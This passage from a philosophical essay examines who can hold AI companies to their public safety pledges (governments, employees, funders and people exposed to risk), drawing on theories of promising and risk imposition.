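On the oath view, though, nobody could forgive a company for dropping a public pledge. Passi points out that if he promises to water his mother's flowers and doesn't, his mother can forgive him but a bystander cannot. On the oath view everyone is a bystander, so nobody can accept the company's apology.

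Nobody could demand compensation either. The company would still have a reason to do the next best thing, but it wouldn't owe this to anyone. Doctors are in a similar position with their oath, but a medical board can discipline a doctor even though she promised the board nothing. AI companies have no professional board. The nearest equivalent is California's Attorney General, who was also promised nothing but can sue a large developer that doesn't follow its published safety framework.

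A company might reply that a pledge without a promisee is only an announcement. In *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, Liberman agrees that someone who announces a resolution to run a marathon hasn't promised anyone, since nobody has accepted. But she argues that people who publicly express a resolution, even insincerely, are committed to acting on it and aren't free to drop it just because a better offer comes along.

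Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, argues that a person can take on an obligation to someone else while keeping the power to release herself from it. He calls this a commitment and places it between a promise and a vow. A public pledge with a revision clause fits this description well. The company owes it to the public to follow the pledge while it is in force, but doesn't have to find someone who can release it from the pledge. Hobbes would object that people aren't bound by obligations they can release themselves from, but a company would still be wrong to quietly ignore its pledge when it could openly end it.

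The same words can be both an oath and a promise, and Liberman gives the example of someone saying "I do" at a wedding. Anthropic's pledge to pause may have been both an oath before the world and a promise to the people who wanted the assurance and accepted it. The oath view explains what the company owed even if nobody was listening, but it is too lenient if it denies that the people who accepted the pledge have a claim on the company.

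### Governments, employees and funders

A government has a claim mainly because the company made the pledge to it. Officials asked for the Washington and Seoul commitments and accepted them, so nearly every theory of promising counts those officials as promisees, and they need not show that they lost anything. A government would have a stronger claim if it relied on the commitments by delaying a law, as Britain may have begun to do in 2024.

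An employee's claim usually rests on her having relied on the pledge, and it is stronger if the company also addressed the pledge to her. OpenAI addressed its pledge to recruits, among others. Anthropic published its pledge for everyone, so an employee who read it before joining has a better claim than other readers mainly because she relied on it when she gave up other work. If a recruiter personally assured her that the company would pause, she was also a promisee and need not prove a loss. An employee who came for the salary and never read the policy has no stronger claim from the pledge than a member of the public.

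If the facts are clear, a funder's claim rests both on having been addressed directly and on having relied on the pledge. In a private meeting the speaker addresses the funder, and a payment made afterwards is good evidence of reliance. Cornell argued in a 2021 article, summarised on PhilPeople, that gambling on a person differs from relying on her, and that people who gamble on someone's conduct have no standing to complain if they lose. Someone who buys Anthropic's shares on the stock market because he guesses that it will stay cautious is arguably gambling, whereas an early investor who asked for an assurance and received it relied on the company. Musk's claim is mixed, because he gave most or all of his money before he asked for a firm commitment.

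### The people exposed to the risk

The children outside Nora's school have a claim that she not endanger them by driving recklessly. They would have it even if she had never pinned up the note, if she had taken it down the next day, or if every adult in the village had told her to forget it. People whom an AI model could harm have a claim of the same kind. The company cannot revise this claim, which doesn't depend on their having read, accepted or believed a policy.

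Liberman discusses a similar example of Rosati's, in which someone promises not to torture a third person. The promisee can release him from the promise, but he still may not torture anyone. Liberman replies that the release still matters, because if he does torture someone, it affects what kind of wrong he does and to whom. So if a new administration waived the White House commitments, a company that released a dangerous model would no longer be breaking its word to the government, but it could still wrong the people it endangered.

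In the case of the water company whose hydrants lacked pressure, Cardozo contrasted withholding a benefit with having "launched a force or instrument of harm". A developer that trains a model able to help someone make a biological weapon, and then guards it badly, is closer to the second description, because it made the model, whereas the water company did not start the fire. The developer could therefore less plausibly say that it only failed to protect people.

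The duty not to endanger people cannot forbid every risk, because then nobody could drive. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, proposed in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Pedestrians accept some danger from traffic and gain from the deliveries and ambulances it includes. People disagree about whether AI passes this test, and it may pass for some of those exposed but not for others. A farmer who never uses a language model would share the risk of an engineered pandemic without sharing most of AI's benefits.

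It is also unclear whether people's complaints about small risks add up. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 8,000 people chosen at random from the world's 8 billion. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8,000, or 80. Each person's risk is 80 in 8 billion, or one in 100 million, which is roughly an American's risk of dying while driving a mile. If people can complain only about their own risk, each has a very weak complaint, but if their complaints add up, the release is comparable to an act that is certain to kill 80 people. Most people would not excuse a company because it had spread the risk across many people, and laws on dangerous industries take account of the total risk.

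Competition is a better defence here than against the charge of breaking a promise. Nora may not drive drunk just because Priya does, and a company may not add to the danger just because its rivals do. But if Anthropic could show that staying at the frontier lowers everyone's total risk, the people exposed would be better off, and it is hard to see how carrying on would wrong them. On Raz's account, a promise to pause could still bind Anthropic, and Anthropic would still be judging its own case.

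People exposed to the gravest risks therefore usually have a stronger claim from the duty not to endanger them than from any pledge. Other complaints depend more on what a company promised. Giving its alignment researchers little computing power would not in itself endanger anyone, provided that OpenAI did not go on to build systems it couldn't control, so its recruits' complaint depends on what it told them. The complaint about Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise rests mostly on the commitments Google had made.

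Pledges can also help settle what the duty not to endanger people requires. It is hard to say in general how much testing is enough, but a company that names a dangerous ability and the safeguards it calls for has given its own answer. American courts often let jurors consider a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, though breaking the rules doesn't prove negligence. If a developer once wrote that it would be unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections, and later trains one without them, it has to explain what it has learned since that makes the risk acceptable, even if it has deleted the old policy.
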